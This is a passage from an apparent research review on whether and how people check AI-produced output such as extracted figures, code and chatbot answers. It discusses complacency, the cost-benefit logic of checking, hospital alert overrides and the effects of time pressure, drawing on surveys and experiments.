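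People whose final answers contained more of the planted errors tended to skip the task details at the start, copy whole sections and edit little. Those whose answers contained fewer read the task carefully first and changed the text after pasting it. Some people hesitated over a wrong answer but accepted it after asking the same assistant a follow-up question.

Liu and colleagues didn't vary the assistant's accuracy or compare different time limits, so their results show what incomplete checking looks like with a language model, but not whether a record of accuracy or a tight deadline causes it. They also told participants to use the assistant, which may have encouraged them to rely on it.

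O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which greater confidence in an AI tool was associated with less scrutiny of its output. They also analysed 527 researchers' accounts of using AI for programming. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation of the output wasn't reliably related to the checks they reported, but was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. People who trust a tool may therefore feel that they have checked its work well, whatever checks they did. But these are recollections of checking code, and the direction of cause is unclear, because someone who has often checked a tool and found nothing wrong has good reason to trust it and check it less.

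Anthropic's experiment with coding-agent testers is also ambiguous. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but by then they had probably seen the agent propose dozens of harmless ones, so either complacency or habituation could explain the decline. The results of the Android app-store experiment are harder to explain by complacency, because risky apps were common throughout. For figures in particular, Beck and colleagues found no effect of early AI errors in their emissions-table experiment, whereas the Berlin researchers did find one with their simulated aid.

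### When checking less is reasonable

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more, which isn't always true. If a system is nearly always right and other work is urgent, watching it less may be the best use of a person's attention. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

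A mistake doesn't prove that someone checked too little either. In Bahner and colleagues' test, 11 of the aid's 12 diagnoses were correct, so a student who accepted all of them would have been wrong only once. It also seems odd to make complacency depend on a performance failure, as the definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* does. If two clerks skipped the same checks and only one received a wrong figure, only that clerk would count as complacent.

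To show that people are complacent, researchers need to say how much checking would be optimal and then show that people do less. Bahner and colleagues partly did this. Using an approach they credit to Moray and Inagaki, they compared students' behaviour with a "normative model" that specifies which readings a person needs to verify a diagnosis. The model defines a complete check, but whether a complete check is worth doing every time also depends on how often the system is wrong, how much harm an error does, how long checking takes and what else the person could be doing. The students had at least been warned to cross-check the aid, and many checked less than the warning called for. An employer's rule that staff must check every figure is a poor standard for judging complacency if they don't have time to follow it.

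Clear evidence that people check accurate systems less would not prove that they are complacent, because someone who sensibly weighed the effort of checking against the risk of errors would also check less. A better test would be to make the system less accurate without telling users, as might happen after a software update or when a new kind of document arrives. Suppose the error rate rises from 1% to 10%. A user who still compares a random 50 figures in every 1,000 with their sources, and recognises the errors among them, would find about five on average, with a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. She could then check more. A user who had stopped checking would keep confirming figures, because nothing on her screen would look different.

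## The view that people check when the check is worth its cost

The accounts clerk may also stop reading because she has decided that most invoice totals aren't worth the time. If so, she should check more often when checking gets quicker, even if the dialog looks the same and the system is no less reliable. We wouldn't expect that change if the cause were habituation or complacency.

A simple rule captures the idea. A check is worth doing if

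*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the figure is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the loss that finding it avoids, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose an AI system gets 2% of invoice totals wrong, a clerk finds 80% of the errors in the totals she checks, and each error she catches saves $100. A check then saves $1.60 on average. If it takes 48 seconds and her time is worth $60 an hour, it costs $0.80, so she should check. She should not check if a deadline triples the value of her time, or if a better AI system gets fewer than 1% of totals wrong.

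| Situation | Average saving | Cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 2% of totals wrong | $1.60 | $0.80 | Yes |
| Deadline, 2% of totals wrong | $1.60 | $2.40 | No |
| Ordinary day, 0.5% of totals wrong | $0.40 | $0.80 | No |

On an ordinary day, checking is worth its cost if more than 1% of totals are wrong, but under the deadline the error rate must be above 3%. The length of the check matters just as much. If a link to the right line of the invoice cut the check to 20 seconds, the check would cost $1.00 under the deadline and would again be worth doing.

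The clerk may also run out of time for checks that are worth making. If she has an hour left and 200 totals to confirm, and each check takes 48 seconds, she can check only 75. She should then choose the totals where an error is most likely or would do the most harm.

Under this rule, a more accurate AI can lead to more wrong totals in the accounts, even when the clerk chooses sensibly. At an error rate of 2%, she checks all 1,000 totals and misses 4 of the 20 errors. At 0.5%, she stops checking, and all 5 errors reach the accounts. The company still saves money, because its total cost falls from $1,200 ($800 for checks and $400 for missed errors) to $500 for missed errors alone.

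Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, develop a fuller mathematical version. Their worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to an AI and check the result with some amount of effort *s*. In the notation above, the net gain from checking is

*p* × *d*(*s*) × (*w* × *V* − *r*) − *c*(*s*),

where *V* is the difference between success and failure to the worker, *w* is the chance that the worker gets the task right when redoing it, and *r* is the cost of redoing it. The part in brackets takes the place of *L*. It is smaller than the harm the error would do, because someone who finds an error still has to put it right and may fail.

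In this version, checking is also a matter of degree. A little effort catches the obvious errors, but further checking takes more effort and finds less, so a rational worker may glance at a figure without going back to its source. This model describes a rational worker, and Huang and colleagues don't test whether real workers behave this way.

### Cheaper checks in a maze

The best experimental evidence comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 online workers saw mazes with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion about which was right. The researchers simulated the AI and normally made it wrong 20% of the time. Participants learned whether they had been right after each practice maze, but not during the main part. The researchers measured the share of wrong suggestions people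 accepted, which they call overreliance and which is the same as undercorrection.

People who saw only the AI's suggestion had to solve the maze to check it. They accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Other participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, and a wrong route always went through a wall. Following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much less work than solving a 50-by-50 maze, and in mazes of that size the highlighting reduced overreliance. It made no clear difference in the easy and medium mazes.

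Some participants got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted line, and did no better than people who saw no route. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it that way accepted a wrong suggestion. A larger bonus for right answers also reduced overreliance.

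Some of these results support the account better than others. People may accept more errors in a larger maze because they try to solve it and get lost, rather than because they decide not to try. The blue line makes the error so obvious that people hardly have to decide whether to check. The highlighted line makes errors easier to find, as well as reducing the effort of looking for them. The bonus is the best test because it doesn't make the maze any easier.

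Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlighting to help in medium mazes, but it didn't. They later suggested that these mazes weren't hard enough for highlighting to save much effort. That may be right, but an account that can explain any disappointing result this way is hard to refute without a separate measure of how much effort people save.

Their last study offered 76 people a series of choices between doing a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with the route shown for fewer credits, and adjusted the lower amount after each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. In medium mazes, 100 credits were worth ten cents. So people notice the effort and will give up a little money to avoid it. But highlighting hadn't clearly reduced overreliance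 in medium mazes, so they may value an aid that saves them work without using it to catch more errors.

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) found something similar with a game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations shortened the time people took, but didn't reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people use chatbots and other AI advisers, suggests a reason. Sources make an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. For an AI-produced figure, the equivalent of the highlighted line would be the page number and the original line of the table, rather than an explanation of how the AI arrived at it.

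The mazes differ from office work in that little was at stake, some participants enjoyed the task, and the AI was wrong one time in five, which gives people far more reason to check than an error rate of one in a hundred. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't test time pressure, but they discuss a study of clinicians who had no time to read explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. In terms of the rule, they wanted one good estimate of *p* so that they wouldn't have to check each patient's prediction separately.

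### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Researchers can test this view outside the laboratory by using patients' charts to judge whether doctors were right to dismiss hospital alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 such studies. Across the studies, doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. A common reason for overriding an alert was that the doctor planned to monitor the patient.

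A share of appropriate overrides at the upper end of that range may reflect good judgement, but a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would also have a high share if most alerts were pointless. Comparing different types of alert within one study is more informative, because doctors who weigh the value of each alert should override the useless types more often than the useful ones. The review includes a study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues that allows this comparison. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers did not judge appropriate.

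| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although overriding was nearly always right for allergy alerts and nearly always wrong for kidney alerts. This is evidence against the idea that they weighed each alert accurately. They may have underestimated the danger to patients with weak kidneys, or applied one opinion of the alert system to every alert. Effort could also have played a part, if acting on a kidney alert means working out a new dose.

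The pattern varies. In one intensive care unit in the review, doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. But across five types of alert in that unit, the researchers counted 16.5 actual or potential drug-related harms per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

The rule also implies that doctors should pay more attention when a mistake would be more dangerous. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) provides data on this from a hospital emergency department in Seoul, where 611 doctors received 102,887 medication alerts between July 2016 and December 2017 and overrode 63.8% of them. Nurses had graded each patient's severity on a five-point scale when the patient arrived.

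| Severity of the patient's condition | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most severe) | 1,597 | 57.1% |
| 2 | 8,985 | 60.3% |
| 3 | 45,759 | 62.4% |
| 4 | 41,171 | 65.7% |
| 5 (least severe) | 5,375 | 68.6% |

Doctors overrode alerts more often at each step down in the severity of the patient's illness. Severely ill patients get different drugs and may see different doctors, but the pattern remained after Yoo and colleagues adjusted for the doctor's rank and specialty, the patient's main complaint, and the types of alert and drug. After these adjustments, the odds of an override were about 1.5 times as high for the least ill patients as for the most ill. If urgency simply made doctors ignore alerts, we would expect the opposite pattern, since the sickest patients usually need the fastest treatment.

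The study can't show that doctors were weighing the stakes. Alerts for very ill patients may more often have been correct, so a doctor who read every alert with equal care would still override fewer of those. Nobody judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The alerts appeared as a line of text in the order form and didn't interrupt the doctor, so they weren't confirmation checks. The researchers counted an override whenever a doctor left the order unchanged, whether or not the doctor had read the alert. Override rates for the most and least severely ill patients differed by only 11.5 percentage points, so if doctors respond to the stakes, they don't respond very strongly.

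### Plans and single commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. A plan covers a whole piece of work, so a few minutes' reading can prevent hours of wasted effort. Permission requests can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, and most are for harmless commands. Someone who checks only when it is worth the time would read the plan and approve most of the commands with little scrutiny.

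However, users can reject a plan that has no mistakes. They may want a simpler design, a different order of work or a smaller change, or have thought of something new while reading. The 39% therefore includes rejections based on preference as well as on errors, and Anthropic doesn't separate them. An invoice total is either right or wrong, so we shouldn't expect people to reject figures at anything like that rate.

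Habituation could also explain the gap, because users see far fewer plans than commands and each plan reads differently from the last. A better test would plant the same error in a plan for some users and in a single command for others, then count how many in each group caught it. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands didn't include plans, and its testers had so little to lose that someone who checked only when it was worthwhile might also have approved everything.

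### Misjudged odds and other people's losses

The clerk notices how much time a check takes whenever she does one. She has to guess the other three quantities, and she may never find out that she guessed wrong, because an error she lets through may surface months later in someone else's accounts. So even if people weigh the time a check takes against its benefits, they may give too much weight to the time.

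The researchers in O'Brien and colleagues' survey seem to have chosen their checks partly by convenience. Running the AI's code appears in 52.8% of their accounts, automated tests in 3%, and review by another person in 2%. Running code is quick and exposes crashes, but a program can run without crashing and still produce the wrong number. A researcher who relied only on running the code could easily overestimate *d*.

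*d* is hard to estimate even with good records. Huang and colleagues estimate it for one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both with and without an AI's output. Their figures imply that the clinician agreed with experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 when working with the AI, while the AI alone did so in 14 cases. They infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate depends on the one additional case that the clinician and AI together got right compared with the AI alone, and Huang and colleagues offer it only as an illustration of how to fit the model to data.

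The time and money needed for a check also vary from person to person. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists obstacles for people in places with poor infrastructure, including unreliable connections, paywalls, a lack of local reference sources and expensive mobile data. The same dialog may require a few seconds from one user and half an hour and a fee from another.

A more serious problem is that the person who checks often isn't the person who pays for the error. Suppose a wrong total costs the company $100, but the clerk expects only $20 worth of trouble for it. For her, the check in the first example saves $0.32 and costs $0.80, so she skips it, although the company would want her to do it. Huang and colleagues show that this mismatch can leave an employer worse off after introducing AI, even if workers have no bias and judge the AI's accuracy correctly. Overestimating its accuracy makes the problem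 worse. On this view, an employer who finds that staff skip checks should look at what staff gain from doing them before blaming inattention.

Whether people check may also depend on whether their colleagues do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which people are influenced by whether others verify AI output. When the AI was weak and the tasks were hard, verification collapsed if people could see others using the output unchecked, and became almost universal if they could clearly see others verifying it. Making verification take less effort did not reduce the losses from overreliance. The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, but it suggests that an office where everyone clicks "Correct" might not change just because the check becomes quicker.

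Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos propose in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people rarely think analytically about individual AI recommendations, and instead develop general rules about when to follow them. Such rules can still be consistent with weighing costs, because deciding whether to check also takes time. If the clerk spent ten seconds estimating the risk of each total, that would cost about 17 cents, a fifth of the cost of the check itself. A policy such as checking every invoice over $5,000 and confirming the rest without checking would be cheaper.

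But people who follow a policy adapt more slowly than people who decide afresh each time. A clerk who chose her policy when the system was wrong 0.5% of the time may keep to it after the error rate has risen to 2%. She may also keep checking large invoices out of habit when a deadline arrives, even though the value of her time has tripled. If people work this way, their behavior under time pressure will depend partly on the rules they formed when they weren't in a hurry.

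## How often people check AI output, and what time pressure changes

Most people who use AI say they check some of its output and accept the rest. They do this without a dialog asking them to, so it is a baseline for judging what a confirmation check or a deadline might change.

### What people say they do

Two surveys of American adults from May 2025 asked about checking AI output. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 people who used an AI system at least once a month. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they checked AI results, and sorted 890 usable answers into categories.

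| Answer | Kelley and colleagues | Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always check | 13% | 1.4% (14 people) |
| Check, but not always | 62%, including 28% who just said yes | 94.7% |
| Rarely or never check | 24% | 3.9% (39 people), never only |

The share of respondents who said they always check is about nine times as high in one survey as in the other, although both ran in the same country in the same month. Differences in how the researchers asked probably explain much of the gap. People writing in their own words use "always" loosely. For example, one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents wrote, "I always check if I'm not sure", and then described occasions when they might not check.

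Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as searching online, opening the AI's sources, asking a friend or asking the chatbot how confident it was. Asking for a confidence rating doesn't involve looking at a source. Anyone who occasionally takes even one of these steps can fairly say that they verify some of the time, so the 94.7% figure is weaker evidence of regular checking than it sounds.

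These figures are also shares of people, not of AI answers. Suppose all 1,000 people use AI equally often. If everyone in the 94.7% checks one answer in ten, the 1,000 people together check about 11% of the answers they receive. If everyone in the 94.7% checks nine in ten, the total is about 87%. Both cases are consistent with the survey, so a company can learn very little from it about how many AI-produced figures its staff would check unprompted.

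People also mean different things by checking. A quarter of Kelley and colleagues' respondents (226 people) mentioned comparing the output with another source, the kind of check a figure needs. More may do so without mentioning it, but others described reading the answer through and investigating only if something seemed wrong. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that these people may never check an answer whose errors are hard to spot. This is a particular problem with figures, because errors in them are rarely obvious.

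People's reasons for not checking fit two of the three explanations for skipped checks. Some had checked AI for a while and come to trust it, as the complacency view predicts. Others thought the task was unimportant or the check too slow. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." If a clerk takes 60 seconds to find and type an invoice total by hand, and 48 seconds to check one that an AI system has extracted, checking uses up four-fifths of the time the system saves her, which can discourage her from checking even when she has no deadline.

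Surveys are unlikely to reveal much habituation, because people who click by reflex may not notice that they do it. People may also exaggerate how much they check, since checking sounds responsible. Both surveys describe habits that people formed with the AI models of early 2025, and Kelley and colleagues note that how inclined people are to check may change as models make fewer or subtler mistakes.

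### What logs and browser records add

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used an AI classifier to look for 11 behaviours, including checking facts, in 9,830 conversations with the chatbot Claude. The conversations took place during one week in January 2026, and each included several exchanges. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

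In these conversations, users put more work into instructing Claude but less into questioning the results. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning. The difference in fact-checking is unlikely to be due to chance, because with groups of this size its standard error is at most about 1.5 points if the conversations are independent of each other.

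One possible explanation is that people are less inclined to examine output that looks finished. If so, a figure in a neatly formatted report may get less scrutiny than the same figure in a chat reply. Anthropic also suggests that people may use artifacts for work where facts matter less, such as designing a web page, or may check them elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

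Conversation logs are a poor measure of whether people complete checks of figures, because the most useful check usually takes place outside the chat. The logs don't show when a user opens the original PDF in another window and compares every number. A user who asks Claude whether it is sure, meanwhile, may look like a careful checker.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown next to a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was wrong on three. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited. One question had a number as its answer. It asked for the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The right answer was 2009, and the chatbot's answer was 2000.

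Some participants always checked and others never did. Their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, influenced whether they checked more than the properties of the answer did. This fits Buçinca and colleagues' suggestion that people follow general rules about when to rely on AI. It also suggests that people who don't check are unlikely to check even the answers that most need checking.

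In Warren and colleagues' survey, however, hardly anyone said they always or never check. The two results are compatible because, with only six questions, someone who checks a random 80% of answers has a 26% chance of checking all six. People may also consistently check some kinds of answers, such as medical advice, but not others, such as quiz answers. In the survey, 38.9% said that an important or high-stakes subject motivated them to double-check.

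Yazan and colleagues paid participants £0.10 for each question they answered, so they had little reason to spend several minutes checking one answer. The chatbot was also wrong half the time, far more often than a company would accept from software that extracts figures. Participants might have checked less if it had usually been right, or more if they had needed the answers for their work.

Other experiments that Yazan and colleagues describe suggest that people check less when they have a chatbot, but that this doesn't always lead to more mistakes. In one, people answering medical questions with an AI's help checked facts significantly less often and did worse than people without it. In another, people who searched with ChatGPT visited fewer external websites than people who used Google, but their search performance was no worse.

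### Three possible effects of a deadline

A deadline could lead people to begin fewer checks. It could also make the checks they do begin shallower, so that someone opens the table but misreads the column heading. Or people might rely more on the AI's answer, accepting it even when their own reading disagrees. Suppose a clerk accepts every figure unless she finds something wrong with it. Her detection rate is then

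detection rate = *b* × *f* × *r*,

where *b* is the share of wrong figures she begins to check, *f* is the chance that a check reveals the mismatch, and *r* is the chance that she then trusts her own reading over the AI's figure. If these are normally 90%, 90% and 95%, she catches 77% of the errors. A deadline that cut any one of them by a third would bring that down to 51%. Someone who counted only the errors that got through couldn't tell which of the three had changed.

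A manager would need to know how time pressure changes checking, because the remedies differ. If staff begin fewer checks, they may need fewer prompts or more time. If they check less thoroughly, showing the relevant line of the source next to the figure could help. Neither change would be much help to a clerk who sees the mismatch but assumes she has misread the table.

The hospital evidence on urgency is mixed. The Boston staff said they clicked through more alerts during urgent work, but the Seoul doctors overrode fewer alerts for their sickest patients. Neither study compared people with and without a deadline.

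### An experiment with a 30-second limit

The first version of *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) covered only payment, and concluded that pressure to perform well improved people's use of AI advice. A revised version, which reports on 302 online workers, adds a time limit. It concludes instead that financial penalties had minor effects, while the time limit had what Haduong and Smith call a strong negative effect.

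The workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. They gave their own judgement, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. In one condition they could earn a bonus, in another they lost part of a bonus for wrong answers, and in a third they could earn a bonus but had 30 seconds for each review. The AI's prediction sometimes came with an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short statement written by ChatGPT.

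Haduong and Smith used two measures of how well people handled the advice:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers reviews that the worker first got wrong and the AI got right. It is the share of these on which the worker switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers reviews that the worker first got right and the AI got wrong. It is the share of these on which the worker kept the right answer.

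Low self-reliance is a form of undercorrection, since it means that people gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI.

Workers spent an average of about 20 seconds per review under the time limit, compared with 30 without it. Self-reliance, AI reliance and overall accuracy all tended to fall. In a regression, each step up the researchers' pressure scale was associated with a drop of 4.3 percentage points in self-reliance and 1.6 points in accuracy. AI reliance fell by 2.2 points, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The regression combines the penalty and the time limit in a single variable, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the limit, but they suggest that the average effect of pressure was modest.

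Haduong and Smith say that rushed workers relied heavily on the AI's advice, and some workers agreed. One said that in the timed cases they "just went with it", whereas in the other parts of the study they had looked for typos and missing punctuation. But if people had only become more willing to follow the AI, they would have accepted more good advice as well as more bad, so AI reliance should have risen while self-reliance fell.

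Suppose a worker normally accepts 60% of good advice and rejects 80% of bad advice, and a time limit then changes how they handle a fifth of the reviews.

| What the worker does on a fifth of reviews | AI reliance | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 60% | 80% |
| Accepts the AI's answer without thinking | 68% | 64% |
| Keeps their own first answer without thinking | 48% | 84% |
| Guesses | 58% | 74% |

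Of these changes, only guessing lowers both AI reliance and self-reliance. In the experiment, both fell under the time limit when the AI gave either kind of explanation. When it gave none, self-reliance fell but AI reliance hardly changed. These results look more like hurried judgement than simple obedience to the AI, perhaps with some workers deferring and others guessing. Someone who guesses when confirming a figure may also reject correct ones, so overcorrection could rise along with undercorrection.

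Haduong and Smith compare the drop in performance to choking, where anxiety makes people do worse in important situations. They argue that workers had time to spare, since they used only 20 of the 30 seconds on average. The averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Suppose that without a limit, half of the decisions take 15 seconds and half take 45, for an average of 30. Cutting off the longer decisions at 30 seconds lowers the average to 22.5, even if nobody hurries the short ones. Some workers may therefore have had too little time for difficult reviews, even if they had time left on easy ones.

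Still, lost time may not fully explain the time limit's effect. Workers who faced a penalty spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but were hardly more accurate. Workers may also have stopped early because missing the deadline could cost them the bonus. That would be reasonable under the experiment's rules, but a clerk with a deadline at the end of the day wouldn't have the same reason to rush each figure.

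If anxiety is part of the problem, slowing people down could help even when they are short of time. Haduong and Smith cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in which people diagnosed imaginary aliens from their symptoms under time pressure. Slowing down those who relied too much on AI could improve their performance. Haduong and Smith also cite Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who used extra time to weaken anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information seen. An AI-produced figure in a confirmation prompt could act as an anchor if people see it before the source.

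The hotel-review task is quite unlike checking a figure, because workers had no source to open that would show whether a review was genuine. The experiment therefore can't show whether a deadline reduces the number of checks people begin. Workers judged reviews little better than chance, and some admitted to guessing. The time they spent on each review roughly indicates how thorough they were, and the two reliance measures show how they responded to the AI's advice.

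The effect of a time limit on checking figures probably depends on whether it leaves enough time for the check. A clerk who needs 48 seconds to find an invoice and compare the total can't do it properly in 30. If a link to the right line cuts the check to 20 seconds, the same limit might do little harm. Haduong and Smith tested only one limit, so they couldn't show whether performance falls gradually as limits get shorter or drops sharply once people can no longer finish.

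Ten workers also said they relied on the AI more after it had agreed with their first few judgements. This resembles complacency, but agreement was a poor reason for trust here, because agreement with someone who is right only about half of the time doesn't show that an AI is accurate. A clerk gets much better evidence by comparing the AI's figure with an invoice.

### What people say they do when time is short

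People in several studies say they check less when they are in a hurry. One of the eight AI users Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would open a chatbot's sources, but added, "let's say I'm in a rush. I probably would not want to". Kelley and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which knowledge workers named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically about AI output. These accounts suggest that people begin fewer checks when time is short, though the interviewee was describing a hypothetical situation.

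*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed accounts, from an experiment in which 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts of about 300 words on papers about Mars exploration. They could question a chatbot about the papers and look at the evidence behind its answers. They had instructions to aim for about 20 minutes per task, but nothing forced them to stop.

In written comments afterwards, more than half of the participants mentioned time constraints. One said the short time made them depend on the AI more, and that they "spent less time revising and checking the results" than they otherwise would have. Another didn't believe everything the AI said but considered it close enough for the task.

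All the participants had the same guidance, so there is no group with more time to compare them with. Some of the pressure also came from the software, whose response times one participant called "excruciatingly slow". A clerk who has to wait for each source document to load would have the same problem, and a faster system might help her more than a later deadline.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues did measure how much of the AI's draft people kept. They counted the words that each person added, deleted or replaced, ignoring minor words such as "the", and calculated

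reliance = 1 − (number of word changes ÷ length of the longer version).

Each participant did one task with ordinary source citations and the other with PaperTrail, an interface that linked individual claims in the AI's answers to evidence in the papers. They trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail, rating their trust at 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 after using ordinary citations. But they kept about the same amount of the draft in both tasks, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.73. Someone who changed 75 words in a 300-word draft without altering its length would score 0.75.

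People became more doubtful but didn't change more of the text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think the limited time was partly responsible, along with the effort of learning a cluttered interface. However, the amount of editing doesn't measure how much people checked, because someone who checks thoroughly and finds nothing wrong has no reason to edit. One participant made no changes to the text but asked the chatbot several questions to verify its accuracy.

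The results may also make people look more careful than they are. Thirty-eight people completed the experiment, and the researchers excluded 12 whose data they considered invalid. Some of the 12 had spent less than ten minutes on each task and hadn't used the tools. Excluding them makes sense when comparing two interfaces, but they may be the best examples of how busy staff behave when they don't want to check something.

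Time pressure can also change what people have to check. For *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four participants in a hackathon, where teams had 28 hours over two days in September 2025 to build software. None of the four teams had rules about AI, but all four interviewees said they wanted to check or adjust its output before using it. One said they still had to check the code line by line.

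Another interviewee, a computer science student, normally asked AI for small pieces of code that were easy to review. At the hackathon, the student said, "I had to let it write a bigger chunk of code", and later worried about not being able to explain every part of it. The clerk would be doing the equivalent with figures if she asked an AI system for a finished report with 200 totals instead of confirming each total as the system extracted it. She would then have to find the figures in the report and match them with their invoices before she could check them.

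Zhou and colleagues write that participants abandoned their habit of working in small pieces, but they quote only this student as having done so. A software engineer working in data science said they often couldn't judge whether the AI had done the right thing because their background in mathematics was weak. More time might not have helped. Similarly, some figures in a report depend on calculations that the person approving them couldn't check without help.

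Only Haduong and Smith compared people with and without a time limit. The other studies asked people about their experience or measured their behaviour under one set of conditions.

| Study | Fewer checks begun | Shallower checks | More reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haduong and Smith, time limit | Not measured | Time per review | Measured through changes of answer |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues, 20-minute guidance | Not measured | Reported by a participant | Reported by a participant; share of AI text kept, with no comparison of time limits |
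| Zhou and colleagues, hackathon interviews | Not measured | Larger pieces of code, reported by one student | Not measured |
| Warren and colleagues, interviews | One person's prediction | Not measured | Not measured |

Zhou and colleagues propose a follow-up study that would combine observation, surveys and logs of what people ask the AI and how it responds. Like Anthropic's logs, these wouldn't show whether someone opened a source elsewhere. Researchers could fill that gap by using the browser extension from Yazan and colleagues' study and randomly giving some people a deadline. If each person makes one decision, the study would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who open the source. To measure the other two effects, the researchers would also have to plant wrong figures and ask people what they had read in the source before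 they confirmed.

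## Whether people who check AI-produced figures find the errors

People who check a figure can still miss an error in it. The closest study of how often this happens is the emissions-table experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which 2,784 online workers in the United States compared values with tables from company reports. Experts had already determined the correct values, so the researchers could measure how often workers caught the errors.

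Each worker read three screens of instructions, saw two examples and then checked ten values, each against its own table. The same three tables always came first. Of the values shown with the other seven, four were wrong and three were right. Beck and colleagues scored only these seven, because they used the first three to shape workers' first impression of the AI. They randomly varied three things:

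- The first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- Workers who clicked "Incorrect" either had to type the right value or could simply move on.
- Workers either could or couldn't win a bonus of £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%.

On average, workers judged about two-thirds of the seven values correctly, only somewhat better than the 57% they would have scored by clicking "Incorrect" every time without reading anything. Accepting every value would have scored 43%.

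### Which errors people caught

Detection depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Planted error | Workers who rejected the value |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Value that broke the reporting rules | 31% |

Workers were slightly worse at rejecting a number that was in the table but in the wrong cell. They did far worse when they had to know whether a number in the table counted, although the rules for this appeared at the bottom of every screen.

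Beck and colleagues didn't record where workers looked, but the altered digits give a rough idea of how many compared the values with the table. If nobody rejected a value without comparing it, at least 82% of workers checked the altered digits against the table. If as many checked the value that broke the rules, then about half of all workers (82% minus 31%) compared it with the table and accepted it anyway. Most of the failures to catch that value would then come from misunderstanding the rules, and getting more people to look at the table wouldn't fix them.

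Workers also rejected correct values that they didn't understand. Only 21% accepted the AI's correct value for BlackBerry. To see that it was correct, they had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions, which come from purchased electricity, in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based method uses those of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that online workers were unlikely to know the difference. An accountant who prepares these reports might do much better.

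Checkers may catch a smaller share of errors as an AI system gets better at copying. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 figures: 10 altered digits, 5 values from the wrong cell and 5 breaches of the rules. At the detection rates above, a checker would catch about 14 of them. If a new version made only the 5 breaches of the rules, the checker would catch one or two. Fewer errors would get through, but the detection rate would fall from 68% to 31%.

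### Time spent and attitudes to AI

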